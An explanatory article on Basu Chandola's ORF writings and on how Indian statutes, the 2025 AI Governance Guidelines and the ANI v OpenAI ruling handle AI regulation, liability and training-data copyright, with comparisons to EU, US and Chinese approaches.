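# Basu Chandola on AI regulation, liability and copyright in India

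## Chandola's work and the Indian laws he writes about

Basu Chandola is an associate fellow at the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a think tank in New Delhi. He studies how governments regulate digital markets and technologies. His subjects include competition law, artificial intelligence (AI), the handling of data, online security and digital public infrastructure (in India, shared systems such as the Aadhaar identity number and the UPI payment network). India has no general statute on AI, so a court deciding whether a company may train a model on a newspaper's archive, or who pays when a chatbot's bad advice injures someone, must apply laws that Parliament wrote for websites, books, household goods and customer databases. Chandola writes about how far those laws cover AI and what India should add to them.

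### Posts in government and at ORF

Chandola has twice worked for the Indian government, according to his Observer Research Foundation (ORF) profile page, *Basu Chandola*. During India's G20 presidency, from December 2022 to November 2023, he was a consultant to the G20 Secretariat in the Ministry of External Affairs and contributed to the G20 High-Level Principles on Harnessing Data for Development. ORF later seconded him to the secretariat of the India AI Impact Summit, an intergovernmental meeting that New Delhi hosted in February 2026. He did research, drafting and negotiation for its Human Capital Working Group, which dealt with skills and jobs.

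The summit secretariat was under the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which leads on AI policy and administers two of the four statutes described below. Chandola has therefore worked for the ministry whose policy he analyses. But his two book chapters on AI came out in January 2025, more than a year before the summit, and skills policy has little to do with copyright and liability. The Ministry of Commerce and Industry, not MeitY, is responsible for copyright.

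ORF is a non-profit research institute with offices in Delhi, Mumbai and Kolkata and branches in the Middle East and America. It runs the Raisina Dialogue, an annual foreign-policy conference, with the Ministry of External Affairs. Reliance Industries, an oil-to-telecoms conglomerate, backed ORF from its founding in 1990 and was its main donor for many years. Reliance has a commercial stake in digital regulation because it controls Jio, India's largest mobile network. Other companies, foreign foundations and governments, including India's, have since given money to ORF, which publishes a declaration of contributions.

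The Observer Research Foundation listed 314 items under AI in mid-January 2026, including translations into Indian languages. Its commentaries carry a notice that the views are the author's own, so a colleague's argument is not evidence of what Chandola thinks.

### Signed writings on data and AI

Chandola's signed work on these subjects includes a 2022 essay, "Assessing India's Position on Data Protection", from the year in which the government withdrew one data protection bill and drafted another. The rest of the list comes from a single book, Nandi, Chandola and Sarma's *India's AI Imperative* (2025), a collection of fifteen essays that ORF published that January. Chandola's name is on three parts of it:

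- the editors' note, with his co-editors Anulekha Nandi and Anirban Sarma;
- "Strengthening Institutions and Governance: Building India's AI Competencies", with Nandi and Debajyoti Chakravarty;
- "Data as Fuel for AI Aspirations", which he wrote alone.

Both chapters are in a part of the book called "Building National Competencies", alongside one chapter on computing infrastructure and another on the workforce. The editors thus treat regulation and data as part of national capability, much as they treat chips and engineers.

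Their joint note makes the same case in brief. The editors write that optimism about Indian AI has to take account of the country's computing capacity, its supply of data and advanced skills, and the need to balance innovation against legal priorities. They also argue that the centres of AI innovation and regulation abroad hold power over India, either because they have consolidated the resources or because their rules apply outside their own territory. As evidence of where India stands, they cite an International Monetary Fund index that ranked it 72nd of 174 countries and a Boston Consulting Group study that placed it in the top ten of 73. The two rankings are too far apart to be measuring the same thing, and the editors acknowledge the gap. They conclude only that most indexes show technical talent as a strength, and infrastructure and the regulatory landscape as areas that need work.

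In the note, the editors wrongly connect AI adoption by 2027 with India's ambition to become a $26 trillion economy. The article they cite gives that figure for 2047, the centenary of independence ("India@100").

Chandola wrote none of the pieces that the Observer Research Foundation had tagged "liability" by April 2025 (Nandi wrote or co-wrote all of them), but Chandola may have written about liability in pieces without that tag.

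### Information Technology Act, 2000

The committee behind MeitY's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 concluded that existing legislation can manage a substantial part of the risk from AI. It advised the government to look for gaps and amend particular laws where it finds them, according to Khaitan & Co's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). The government is also working on a proposed AI law, Outlook Business reports in *What is safe harbour and why is India rethinking it*. In the meantime, the older statutes apply. Of these, the committee most wanted to amend the Information Technology Act.

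Parliament passed the Act to give electronic records and signatures the legal standing of paper ones. The Act also set special rules for companies that carry other people's material. Section 2(1)(w) defines an *intermediary* as anyone who, on behalf of another person, receives, stores or transmits a particular electronic record, or provides a service with respect to it. The Act's examples include internet providers, web hosts, search engines, online marketplaces and cyber cafés. Because the definition refers to a "particular electronic record", a social network is an intermediary for a user's post but not for a press release it writes itself. Rajkotwala and Ghopesh (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence under India's IT Rules*, accordingly read the definition as tied to functions that a service performs on existing records.

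Section 79, which Parliament rewrote in 2008, contains the *safe harbour*, under which an intermediary is not liable for third-party information that it hosts or makes available if it meets certain conditions. It must either do no more than give access to a communication system on which other people's information is transmitted or stored, or show that it did not start the transmission, choose the recipient, or select or modify the information. It must also observe due diligence under rules that the government makes.

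An intermediary loses the protection if it conspired in or induced the unlawful act, or if it has actual knowledge of unlawful material and fails to remove it promptly. In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), the Supreme Court read "actual knowledge" narrowly, to mean knowledge from a court order or a government notification.

The Act does not mention AI, but amendments in February 2026 extended MeitY's rules under it to AI-enabled services. It is disputed whether a chatbot that composes its own answers can claim the safe harbour, because Parliament had passive platforms in mind, as Bar and Bench's *When AI gets it wrong, who pays?* notes.

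Other sections apply to AI companies however that dispute is resolved. Mondaq's *India's AI Governance Regime* gives the example of a credit-scoring service that pools bank statements, credit histories and tax data for machine learning. If the service leaks the data, it may owe compensation under section 43A, which covers negligent handling of sensitive personal data. If it trained on stolen data, it may be liable under sections 43 and 66, which cover taking data from a computer without permission.

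### Copyright Act, 1957

The Copyright Act gives the owner of a work exclusive rights, including the rights to reproduce it, adapt it and communicate it to the public. Anyone who does one of these things without permission infringes copyright unless an exception applies. Section 52 lists the exceptions. The first, *fair dealing*, covers private or personal use, including research; criticism or review; and reporting current events and current affairs.

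A defendant's use must serve a purpose on the statute's list, and it must also be fair. To judge fairness, the Kerala High Court in *Civic Chandran v. Ammini Amma* (1996) weighed how much the defendant took, why, and whether the new work was likely to compete with the old one. The closed list is the main difference from American fair use, under which a court can excuse a use whose purpose the statute doesn't list.

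Under section 52, storing a work electronically for a listed purpose does not infringe copyright, so making a digital copy does not by itself defeat an AI developer's defence. But the fair-dealing clause excludes computer programs, which have their own narrower exceptions. A developer who trains a model on other people's code therefore has a weaker defence than one who trains on prose.

The Act does not mention AI, and it has no exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works. Courts must assess training and outputs "under the same rules developed for human conduct" (AZB & Partners, *Regulating Generative AI*, 2025). The Delhi High Court has begun to do so, and on 24 July 2026 it refused the news agency ANI an interim injunction against OpenAI. AZB & Partners (2026) describes the court's findings on fair dealing and AI training as the first of their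 kind. In the working paper *One Nation One License One Payment* (2026), a government committee proposed replacing case-by-case argument with a mandatory blanket licence.

The Act comes closer to addressing AI in its rules on output. Since amendments in 1994, it has treated the person who causes a "computer-generated" work to be created as its author. Abbott (2026) points out in *Indian Copyright Office makes landmark decision on AI-generated works* that American law has no equivalent. The provision only settles who the author is, so it doesn't help a developer who copied someone else's work to train the system.

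### Consumer Protection Act, 2019

This Act replaced a 1986 consumer law and added a chapter on *product liability*, the duty of a manufacturer, seller or service provider to compensate a consumer for harm from a defective product or a deficient service. A manufacturer is liable if the product has a manufacturing or design defect, departs from its specifications, breaks an express warranty, or lacks adequate instructions and warnings. A claimant who proves one of these does not also have to prove negligence. Sellers are liable in fewer situations, such as when they had substantial control over the design or altered the product. Service providers are liable for faulty or deficient service, negligence, and withholding information.

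The Act does not mention AI, and three of its definitions make it unclear how far it covers AI systems. A "product" is an article, good or substance in gaseous, liquid or solid state, which fits a robot vacuum cleaner better than a language model used through a browser. A "service" excludes anything provided free of charge, so on a plain reading the user of a free chatbot may have no claim. "Harm" includes injury, death, damage to other property and the distress that goes with them, but excludes commercial or economic loss. If an algorithm wrongly refuses someone a loan, that person would struggle to claim for the loss under the product-liability chapter, but might still be able to complain of deficient service if they count as a consumer of the bank.

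Lawyers disagree about how serious this is. Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas' *Reforming India's AI Liability Regime* (2026) lists the definitions of "product" and "defect" among the limits of the present framework. But a paper from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, which ThePrint reported on, finds the Act adequate on the whole for consumer-facing AI systems. That finding doesn't cover the many systems that make decisions about people without dealing with them directly.

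### Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023

India took five years to go from a first draft to a data protection statute. An expert committee wrote the draft in 2018, the government introduced a bill in 2019, and a parliamentary committee reported on it in December 2021. The government then withdrew the bill and in November 2022 published a new draft, which led to the Act. Carnegie Endowment's *Understanding India's New Data Protection Law* counts the version that passed as the fourth.

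The Act covers personal data in digital form. A company that decides why and how to process such data, called a data fiduciary, needs the person's consent or one of a few other grounds listed in the Act. It must say what it wants the data for, keep the data secure, and report breaches. A Data Protection Board can impose penalties of up to 2.5 billion rupees, which go to the state. The Act gives the injured person no right to compensation. The Act also repeals section 43A of the Information Technology Act, so the customers in the credit-scoring example will lose that route to compensation once the repeal takes effect.

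The Act's exemptions may matter more to AI developers than its duties. The Act does not apply to personal data that people have themselves made public, such as the contents of an open blog, and such pages are a large part of what developers collect from the web. It also exempts data used for research or statistics, provided nobody uses the data to make a decision about a particular person. It is unclear from the text whether commercial model training counts as research.

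The Act does not mention AI either, but its definition of processing covers wholly or partly automated operations on personal data, which is broad enough to include training a model. The rules that MeitY issued in November 2025 come closer to mentioning AI by requiring the largest or most sensitive data fiduciaries, which the government designates, to check that their "algorithmic software" is unlikely to endanger people's rights. Under MeitY's timetable, most of the duties on companies start in May 2027.

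## How India should regulate AI, compared with the EU, the US and China

In their January 2025 chapter, "Strengthening Institutions and Governance", Nandi, Chandola and Chakravarty propose that India set up a central AI regulator and look for a regulatory approach that suits Indian conditions. No other signed commentary by Chandola on the EU AI Act, US policy or the Indian government's 2025 guidelines is known.

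### Indian policy from 2018 to 2024

Nandi, Chakravarty and Chandola start from a timeline of about twenty official initiatives. In 2018, the government appointed a task force on AI in the economy, another on AI in defence, and four MeitY committees, while its policy think tank, NITI Aayog, published a national strategy. These early documents mostly aimed to promote AI. The economic task force wanted tax incentives, data policies and technical standards, and NITI Aayog wanted the state to be a facilitator, promoter and owner of AI. One of the MeitY committees asked for guidelines on fairness, transparency and accountability, but it expected industry to regulate itself under flexible principles. By 2021, NITI Aayog was also calling for stronger regulation.

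Meanwhile, sector regulators acted on their own. In 2019, for example, the securities regulator issued a circular on how mutual funds should report their use of AI.

The government's firmest plan was the Digital India Act, which MeitY outlined in March 2023 and which would define and regulate "high-risk" AI. The next month the government told Parliament that it was not considering a law on AI (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). A year later MeitY told companies to get permission before deploying certain models, then withdrew the demand after an outcry. Carnegie India (2024), the Endowment's New Delhi centre, attributes these reversals to disagreement inside the government, with MeitY itself preferring a "light touch approach". The Digital India Act was still a draft in 2026, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026).

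The three ORF authors agree with Carnegie that India's AI policy shifted back and forth, and they conclude that the country needs a stable and predictable one.

### A regulator, harmonised policy and foreign partners

The most far-reaching of Nandi, Chandola and Chakravarty's four recommendations is a central AI regulator. Earlier policy documents had suggested new bodies for parts of the field, such as data. The three argue that AI, as a general-purpose technology, needs one body to coordinate policy, assess and enforce compliance, and adjudicate. They cite Spain, one of the first countries with an AI supervisory agency. The agency also runs training, public awareness work and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under supervision.

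But Spain is an awkward precedent, because its agency enforces an EU statute that sets out duties and fines. India has no such statute, and the authors do not say which rules their regulator would enforce. A ministry could not create the regulator by circular, because a body that fines companies and decides disputes needs powers from Parliament. The authors are in effect recommending legislation, though they do not say so.

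They also want the government to harmonise its policies. India has separate national missions for AI, supercomputing and semiconductors, and its policy papers differ on whether to prioritise economic growth, national security or the technology industry. The authors suggest separating the considerations that apply to every sector from those specific to one, to help decide how to regulate each.

Their case for international partnerships is more about computing capacity than regulation. India needs foreign help to get that capacity, and they had just described how American export controls keep advanced chips from China. They recommend building on two India–US technology initiatives and on the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental forum that India helped found. The two governments soon replaced one of the initiatives, iCET, with TRUST, which they announced in February 2025.

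### Horizontal rules, vertical rules and a pyramid

The remaining recommendation is to choose an approach that fits India, and the authors compare two foreign models. The EU regulates horizontally, with one law for AI in general, the AI Act of 2024, under which duties increase with the risk of each use. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, puts strict duties on high-risk uses and places few duties on most other systems. China regulates vertically, with separate rules for particular technologies such as recommendation engines and generative AI. *Evolving AI regulation in the US, EU and China* (Verma, Manohar and Banerjee, 2025) describes China's mandatory disclosure of algorithms and tighter control of "deep synthesis", the Chinese term for AI-made or AI-altered media. Policy Circle's *India could lead a third way in AI governance* also describes scrutiny before deployment and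 compulsory labels on synthetic content.

The EU and China both combine horizontal and vertical rules. The EU Act is a horizontal law, but it sets separate duties for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. China's personal information law covers automated decisions of every kind.

Nandi, Chandola and Chakravarty's one objection to the EU's model is that regulators may interpret the risk categories differently. Their ORF colleague Yadav argues in *The Context and Future of the European Union A.I. Act 2024* that the categories are too rigid, which is nearly the opposite criticism. Both can be true of the same law, since a fixed list may contain vague words, but adding detail to make the law less vague would also make it more rigid.

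The chapter proposes "responsive and risk-based regulation", built on a pyramid of support and sanctions. The idea originated with the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite, and the chapter takes it from *'Moving Horizons'* (Saran, Nandi and Patil, 2024), an earlier ORF report that Chandola did not write. A responsive regulator starts with the mildest measure likely to work and goes further only if the company does not cooperate. In Saran and colleagues' version, a company first regulates itself. If that fails, industry or professional bodies step in, then government regulators, and the last resort is to shut the system down. Alongside the sanctions, businesses get support from standards and guidance that help them show they have reduced their risks. Officials, companies, users and academics agree on these and revise them as the technology changes. Saran and colleagues expect companies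 to cooperate more readily when they know the state can impose tougher measures.

This does not really answer the objection about interpretation. Saran and colleagues make the response depend on "risk classification and severity", so someone still has to classify the risk. Officials must also judge whether a company has cooperated and when to escalate, which gives them more discretion than they have under the EU Act. The pyramid's advantage is that a regulator can correct a poor first judgement without waiting for a new law. The regulator needs expert staff to do this, and both ORF publications accept that India would have to build this capacity.

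### A bank's credit-scoring model under each approach

In a hypothetical case that comes from neither ORF publication, a bank scores loan applicants with a model it trained on its own past lending. The model turns down women who run small shops more often than men with similar repayment records.

The EU Act lists scoring individuals' creditworthiness as a high-risk use, so the model's category is clear. The bank must manage the model's risks, examine the training data for bias, keep technical documentation and arrange for human oversight. If it had bought the model, most of these duties would fall on the vendor, because the Act puts the main burden on providers, as Mondaq's *AI Regulation in a Fragmented World* points out. The ORF authors' worry about interpretation applies when officials decide whether the data were "sufficiently representative", which Spanish and German officials might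 well judge differently. By default, those officials would come from the country's financial supervisor, so even in the EU, a specialist AI agency doesn't necessarily police a bank's use of AI.

Under China's vertical rules, much depends on whether a rule exists for this type of system. The model neither recommends nor generates content, so it probably falls outside the rules on those technologies. The applicants would have to rely on the personal information law, which requires automated decisions to be transparent and fair.

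Under the pyramid, the bank would first test its own model, perhaps with a benchmark from the regulator. If the bank didn't act on the result, a banking association would step in, then the central bank, which could order changes and, as a last resort, make the bank switch off the model. This process takes few resources if the bank is willing to fix the fault. If it isn't, women keep being refused loans while each step fails, so a regulator would need the power to skip steps when the harm is serious.

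### The EU and US since January 2025

The authors write that India, "unlike" the EU and the US, does not want to regulate AI heavily. This echoes the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, who rejected heavy regulation of the American and European sort, according to a news report they cite. Heavy regulation was a fair description of the EU's approach but a doubtful one of the US's even at the time, because Congress had passed no general AI law and the federal government relied on executive orders, agency guidance and older sectoral statutes.

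The chapter was soon plainly wrong about US policy. The month it came out, Carnegie Endowment (2025) expected the incoming Trump administration to repeal President Biden's executive order on safe AI, and Trump did so on his first day in office. Within days he issued another order, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". *India's Dormant Attitude towards AI Regulations* (Choudhary and George, 2025) treats this order as the American counterpart to the EU Act, although its purpose was to remove rules. That July the administration's AI Action Plan promised to cut "burdensome" regulation, according to Bar and Bench's *Between Brussels and Washington, can India script its own AI destiny?*

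American states, by contrast, have passed their own AI laws, and Takshashila Institution's *State of AI Governance 2025* (2026) describes them as the country's main AI regulators. Colorado, Utah, Illinois, California and Texas all have such laws, many of them about bias in hiring and employment, according to National Law Review. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The National Law Review article overstates the order by describing Trump as "prohibiting" further state laws, since a president cannot cancel state legislation by executive order. The bank in the example would have to follow any rules its state has added, as well as a 1974 federal lending law that bans sex discrimination and requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit.

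The EU still regulates AI the most heavily of the four, but it may delay some of its rules. Its bans took effect in February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models that August. Duties for high-risk systems, including credit scoring, were to follow in August 2026. After complaints from industry and some member states, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would delay the credit-scoring duties to as late as December 2027.

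### The 2025 Guidelines and their three bodies

Ten months after the chapter, MeitY published the India AI Governance Guidelines. They rely mainly on existing law, and one of their seven principles is "innovation over restraint". AZB & Partners (2025) notes that the principles apply to every sector and every kind of technology. In that sense they are horizontal, but they are not binding. For instance, developers should make systems explainable "to the extent feasible", but the Guidelines set no penalty for failing to do so.

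The Guidelines recommend three institutions, listed in the government's February 2026 summary as an AI Governance Group, a Technology and Policy Expert Committee, and an AI Safety Institute. The group coordinates policy among ministries and regulators, the committee advises the group, and the institute does research and testing. None of them would have the powers Nandi, Chandola and Chakravarty wanted for their regulator. An enforcing regulator can demand a company's records, order it to change a product and fine it if it refuses. One that adjudicates can also hear both sides of a complaint and give a decision that a court will uphold. If the safety institute found that the bank's model was biased, it could publish the finding or pass it on, but another authority would have to act.

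Banks already have such an authority in the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank. In June 2026 it published draft guidance on managing the risks of models. *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (Nadkarni, 2026) reports that the draft expressly covers AI systems, including ones that a lender buys from someone else. The Reserve Bank knows how banks lend and can already penalise them, so a central AI regulator might add little here. It would add more where no strong sector regulator exists, such as when an employer uses a similar model to rank job applicants.

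The Guidelines come much closer to the chapter's second recommendation, for harmonised policy, but their critics dislike this focus. Tech Policy Press' *India's New AI Governance Plan Is Much Ado About Nothing* finds them light on detail and largely concerned with how parts of the government coordinate. Malhotra (2025), in *What It Will Take for India’s New AI Governance Guidelines to Work*, is more favourable and credits them with aiming to plug regulatory gaps and enforce accountability. Without a statute, however, enforcement falls to whichever regulator has power over the company.

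### The dispute over a separate AI law

The government long argued that an AI statute would be premature. Law School Policy Review (2026) summarises its reasons: AI changes quickly and is hard to define, so Parliament might pass a "half-baked" law that discourages experiments and holds Indian companies back. A commentary on DataGuidance, a legal research service, adds that one central law could hardly be flexible enough for every use of AI in a country as diverse as India. Delay is another argument against a statute. Most duties in the data protection Act will start almost four years after Parliament passed it, and an AI Act with the same delay would take effect in about 2030.

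Supporters of a binding law answer that voluntary principles give an injured person nothing to enforce. The Law School Policy Review article itself ends by recommending enforceable safeguards, and the DataGuidance commentary concedes that a central law would make the state's intentions clear. Policy Circle's *EU’s AI Act shows the way; India must move to playbooks* objects that India is spending 103 billion rupees on its AI mission to build computing power, "hardware without a matching governance stack". It also warns that the EU's rulebook, as the most complete, will become the standard for everyone else. Tiwari (2026), in *India's AI Reckoning*, recommends that India study the EU's risk tiers and South Korea's comprehensive law.

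The best argument for a statute may be that ministries can make rules only within the limits of an existing Act. India's first binding duties specific to AI, in force since 20 February 2026, deal with synthetic media. They apply only to intermediaries because MeitY made them under the Information Technology Act, as CMS's *AI laws and regulation in India* explains. A ministry that wants to impose duties on developers as such, or to create the regulator described in the ORF paper, will eventually have to go to Parliament.

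During 2026 the government came to accept much of this. In April, *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reported that a new AI Governance and Economic Group was preparing to push for a unified legal framework covering developers of large language models. The group appears to be the Guidelines' governance group under a longer name. On 11 June Vaishnaw told the Press Trust of India that the country needed a new AI law because the world had changed so much since the Information Technology Act of 2000. S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, was more guarded on 3 July. He said that existing law had coped with the first problems but "we may need to make a new law", and gave no date, according to *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* (Kumar, 2026).

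On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within 30 days as the basis for regulation. *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw* (Aryan, 2026) lists its planned subjects as safety and security, a "human-first" approach, skills, inclusion and limiting harm. That range is broad enough to suggest horizontal rules. But Vaishnaw also said that a law alone could not regulate AI, and called for a "techno-legal" approach in which engineers build some of the safeguards into the technology and industry does much of the implementing. This sounds closer to the lower steps of the ORF pyramid than to the EU Act. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) notes that on 23 October the minister said AI's risks now warranted a law, only months after the government had said that India did not need one across all sectors.

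The consultation paper then missed its deadline. Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported on 6 December that the ministry attributed the delay to advances in the most capable models, at a time of worldwide concern about AI and encryption. The government has accepted that India probably needs an AI law, but it has not published a bill or a consultation paper, or said whether the law would create a regulator.

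## Training data and copyright

Chandola's one chapter on training data, "Data as Fuel for AI Aspirations", is about how Indian developers can get enough of it. He has no known signed piece on copyright and generative AI, though his colleague Siddharth Yadav wrote a commentary on that subject for the Observer Research Foundation in March 2024. Copyright still matters to Chandola's argument because someone holds the rights to much of the text that Indian developers need.

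### Government data and Big Tech's data

In his chapter of the January 2025 Observer Research Foundation volume, Chandola cites a government committee's view that an accurate model needs separate datasets for training, fine-tuning and testing. He then reviews what the state has done to supply them. Since 2012, a national policy has covered all data that officials collect with public money, separating what they may share from what they may not. The Open Government Data Portal, which opened the same year, had 475,713 resources, 7,621 catalogues and 247,984 APIs (connections through which software fetches data) when he wrote. A second portal, the National Data and Analytics Platform, had over 4,700 datasets from 53 ministries in December 2024. These counts of files and tables give little idea of how much text a language model could learn from.

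In 2022, MeitY drafted a policy on access to non-personal data, withdrew it after criticism, and in May published a replacement, the draft National Data Governance Framework Policy. The government had not finalised the replacement when the chapter came out.

Chandola's main argument is that these policies mostly open up data the government owns. Large technology companies control much of the proprietary data, and he writes that they dominate the supply through deals with content owners and through data brokers. Indian start-ups, researchers and companies therefore need other sources. He makes five recommendations:

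- get the IndiaAI Datasets Platform, then due in January 2025, running as soon as possible;
- stock it with high-quality datasets in Indian languages as well as English;
- finalise the framework policy and set up a National Data Management Office, so that government datasets follow common standards;
- adopt policies that build trust in AI and address worries about privacy and security;
- make sure government data represent all sections of society, which also means improving internet access.

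MeitY launched the platform as AIKosh in March 2025. But none of the five recommendations would open up the proprietary data that Chandola identifies as the gap. They would give developers substitute data, which would be more useful for some models than others. Ministry statistics are very useful for forecasting crop prices, but building a Hindi chatbot requires a vast amount of ordinary written Hindi, much of it in copyrighted newspapers, books and websites.

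The chapter does not discuss copyright, and wider access to government data would not settle whether developers may use copyrighted works. A ministry that puts its own dataset on an open-data portal has agreed to let others use it, but a newspaper that lets people read an article online has not obviously given permission to copy it for training. The platform's restriction to "non-personal" data doesn't settle the question either, because that is a privacy category, and a novel about invented people can contain no personal data and still be under copyright.

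### Training as fair dealing in ANI v OpenAI

The news agency ANI sued OpenAI in November 2024, claiming that OpenAI had copied and stored its articles to train the models behind ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT reproduced them in its answers. Justice Amit Bansal held 32 hearings, according to CMS's *ANI Media Pvt Ltd v. OpenAI OpCo LLC*. He refused ANI an interim injunction in the Delhi High Court's *ANI Media Pvt. Ltd. v. Open AI OpCo LLC* (2026), taking the preliminary (*prima facie*) view that the training was fair dealing.

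OpenAI admitted that it had stored ANI's articles at least temporarily. *From CCH to ChatGPT* (Geist, 2026) explains that the copyright owner's right of reproduction also covers temporary electronic copies. OpenAI therefore needed an exception, and it relied on fair dealing for "private or personal use, including research". Bansal asked whether training served that purpose, and then whether it was fair.

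ANI argued that a business could not use the exception if its purpose in copying was profit. Bansal answered that Parliament had written "non-commercial" into several other exceptions but not this one. He also relied on *CCH*, a 2004 decision in which Canada's Supreme Court accepted that lawyers are doing research even when they work for paying clients.

ANI also argued that only a human can make private use of a work. Adarsh Ramanujan, one of two independent advisers to the court, agreed. Bansal held that a company can too, and that OpenAI's use was private because nobody outside the company could see the stored articles. He interpreted "research" in a modern sense that includes machine learning, citing a 1996 Supreme Court decision that admitted the evidence of typewriter experts under an Act of 1872, when typewriters were practically unknown.

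In judging fairness, Bansal found that OpenAI used the articles only for training, that this use neither competed with ANI nor harmed its interests, and that ChatGPT served the public interest.

The reading of "private" looks easiest to challenge. The exception originally covered "research or private study". Parliament widened it in 1994 because a narrow reading of "private study" might lead to "harassment to public", which suggests it was more concerned about ordinary readers than companies. Bansal took the amendments as evidence that Parliament kept expanding the exception. He also pointed out that research often comes before a public product, as when a chemist develops a drug. That is a good argument that training is research, but a weaker one that it is private when the company sells the resulting model to the public.

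The finding on harm depends heavily on ANI's failure to produce evidence that it had lost market share or subscription revenue. A publisher with such evidence might do better. Bansal used American cases selectively. He accepted that the American test for fair use doesn't apply in India, but quoted two Californian rulings from 2025, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, to show that training puts books to a new purpose. His discussion of fairness leaves out the *Kadrey* judge's warning that AI-written works could flood the market for the originals, which in many cases would defeat a fair use defence.

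The court has not declared AI training lawful in India. Bansal wrote that his observations would have no bearing on the final outcome. He found no factual basis for infringement through training, because ANI's sample articles appeared after the models' training data ended. He still considered fair dealing, because OpenAI had admitted storing ANI's work.

ANI appealed, and on 15 September the High Court issued notice calling on OpenAI to respond, according to Thapliyal's *Delhi High Court Issues Notice On ANI's Appeal* (2026). ANI argues that Indian law provides for "fair dealing", not "fair use", as Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026) reports. Bansal had made the same distinction, so ANI will have to show that he applied the American doctrine while calling it fair dealing. His reliance on the idea of a new, "transformative"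 purpose gives ANI some support, although Delhi judges had already borrowed that idea in cases about study guides.

### Outputs and their ownership

ANI's claim about ChatGPT's answers failed for separate reasons. Geist notes that Bansal compared the answers with whole articles and found no substantial reproduction. The judge thought ChatGPT had probably found the articles through retrieval, which means looking up outside material before answering, and had not memorised them in training. On that evidence, he also thought that answers produced this way did not infringe.

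A model that repeats whole paragraphs of its training text could infringe copyright through its answers even if the training was lawful. Such repetition would also weaken the defence of the training, since Bansal relied on OpenAI keeping the articles from the public.

Neither of ANI's claims is about who owns a model's output. According to Abbott, the Indian Copyright Office has since decided that a work generated by an algorithm can be original enough for copyright.

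### Creators, developers and the proposed licence

Associations of digital news publishers, book publishers and record companies supported ANI. ANI's side argued that courts should read exceptions to copyright narrowly. ANI, which earns money from subscriptions and from advertising on its own pages, said ChatGPT's summaries drew readers away. It also complained that OpenAI had paid similar news agencies for their work but not ANI.

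Bansal replied that ANI could block OpenAI's crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, and that subscribers who republish ANI's reports could block them too. Blocking gives publishers limited protection. Sites usually tell crawlers to stay away through a file called robots.txt, which has no recognised status in India as a protection measure, according to Law.asia's *AI training and copyright law in India*. Blocking also doesn't compensate publishers for articles that developers have already copied.

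On the developers' side, the Broadband India Forum, an industry body, warned that a ruling for ANI would force developers to get a licence from every agency, newspaper and magazine. Bansal agreed that needing licences from multiple sources would make developing a language model "economically unviable". OpenAI's deals with other agencies suggest that a rich company can afford at least some licences. A small Indian company may not be able to afford them, so a rule that always required permission could widen the gap in proprietary data that Chandola describes.

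A government committee tried to remove that obstacle while ensuring that creators were paid. Its December 2025 working paper, *One Nation One License One Payment*, assessed voluntary deals, an exception for text and data mining, and collective licensing before proposing a hybrid. Developers would get a mandatory blanket licence to train on any copyrighted work they had lawful access to. Owners could not refuse, but they would have a right to payment. A central body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training, would collect a share of developers' revenue and distribute it. A committee appointed by the government would set the rates.

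Thyagarajan reports in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* that the court disagreed with this paper. Bansal objected to licences from many sources, and the committee proposes just one. They disagree less about cost than about whether a developer needs a licence at all.

Critics say the proposal presumes infringement. If training is fair dealing, developers already have the right to do it and have no reason to buy a licence. Arul George Scaria, the court's other adviser, published an article on the committee's plan two months before the ruling. Its title, *An AI Tax in the Name of Copyright* (Scaria 2026), phrases the objection as a question.

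The objection is effective against any claim that developers owe royalties under present law. It is less effective against a new law, because Parliament could exclude commercial training from the fair-dealing exception and require payment. The government would then have to defend the payment on its merits, perhaps by arguing that newspapers need the income to keep reporting.

The start-up Flux Labs AI, which intervened on OpenAI's side, warned that mandatory licensing would hurt small developers, according to Remfry & Sagar's *India's First GenAI Litigation and the Case for a Statutory Licensing Model*.

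### A Hindi model trained on news articles

This hypothetical example comes from none of the sources. A start-up in Indore copies two million articles from the open pages of 40 Hindi news sites. It stores them on a server in Mumbai and trains a model that drafts letters and answers customers' questions for small shops. The start-up's revenue is 50 million rupees a year.

Under Bansal's reasoning, the start-up owes the news sites nothing, because it keeps the articles to itself, uses them only for training and sells a product that doesn't compete with a newspaper. But the start-up would be relying on one judge's provisional view, which is under appeal and which a High Court in another state doesn't have to follow. If it later lost a case, it might have to pay damages or retrain the model.

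The defence would be weaker if the start-up sold a daily digest of Hindi news, especially if the publishers could show that readers had cancelled subscriptions. It might also be weaker if the start-up had bypassed a paywall. Bansal held that the statute's bar on "infringing" copies applies only to computer programs, but he also noted that ANI's articles were free to read and that ANI did not accuse OpenAI of bypassing a paywall. Law School Policy Review's *Panel Discussion on ANI v OpenAI* (2026) discusses, as an unsettled question, whether developers must acquire their data lawfully.

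Under the proposed licence, the start-up could train on all 40 sites without asking the publishers, and they could not refuse. It would have to pay for access to paywalled articles. If the royalty were 1% of revenue, a figure invented for this example, it would owe 500,000 rupees a year, even if it made a loss. In return, it would no longer have to worry about being sued over the training. The licence would not cover a chatbot that printed whole articles in its answers. The central body would still have to decide how to divide the money among the 40 publishers and everyone else whose work the start-up had used.

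In the EU, the start-up could also copy the open pages for commercial training, under a 2019 directive's exception for text and data mining. But publishers can opt out by reserving their rights in a machine-readable form. If 15 of the 40 sites had done so, the start-up would have to drop their articles or negotiate. Neither Indian approach would let publishers refuse in this way.

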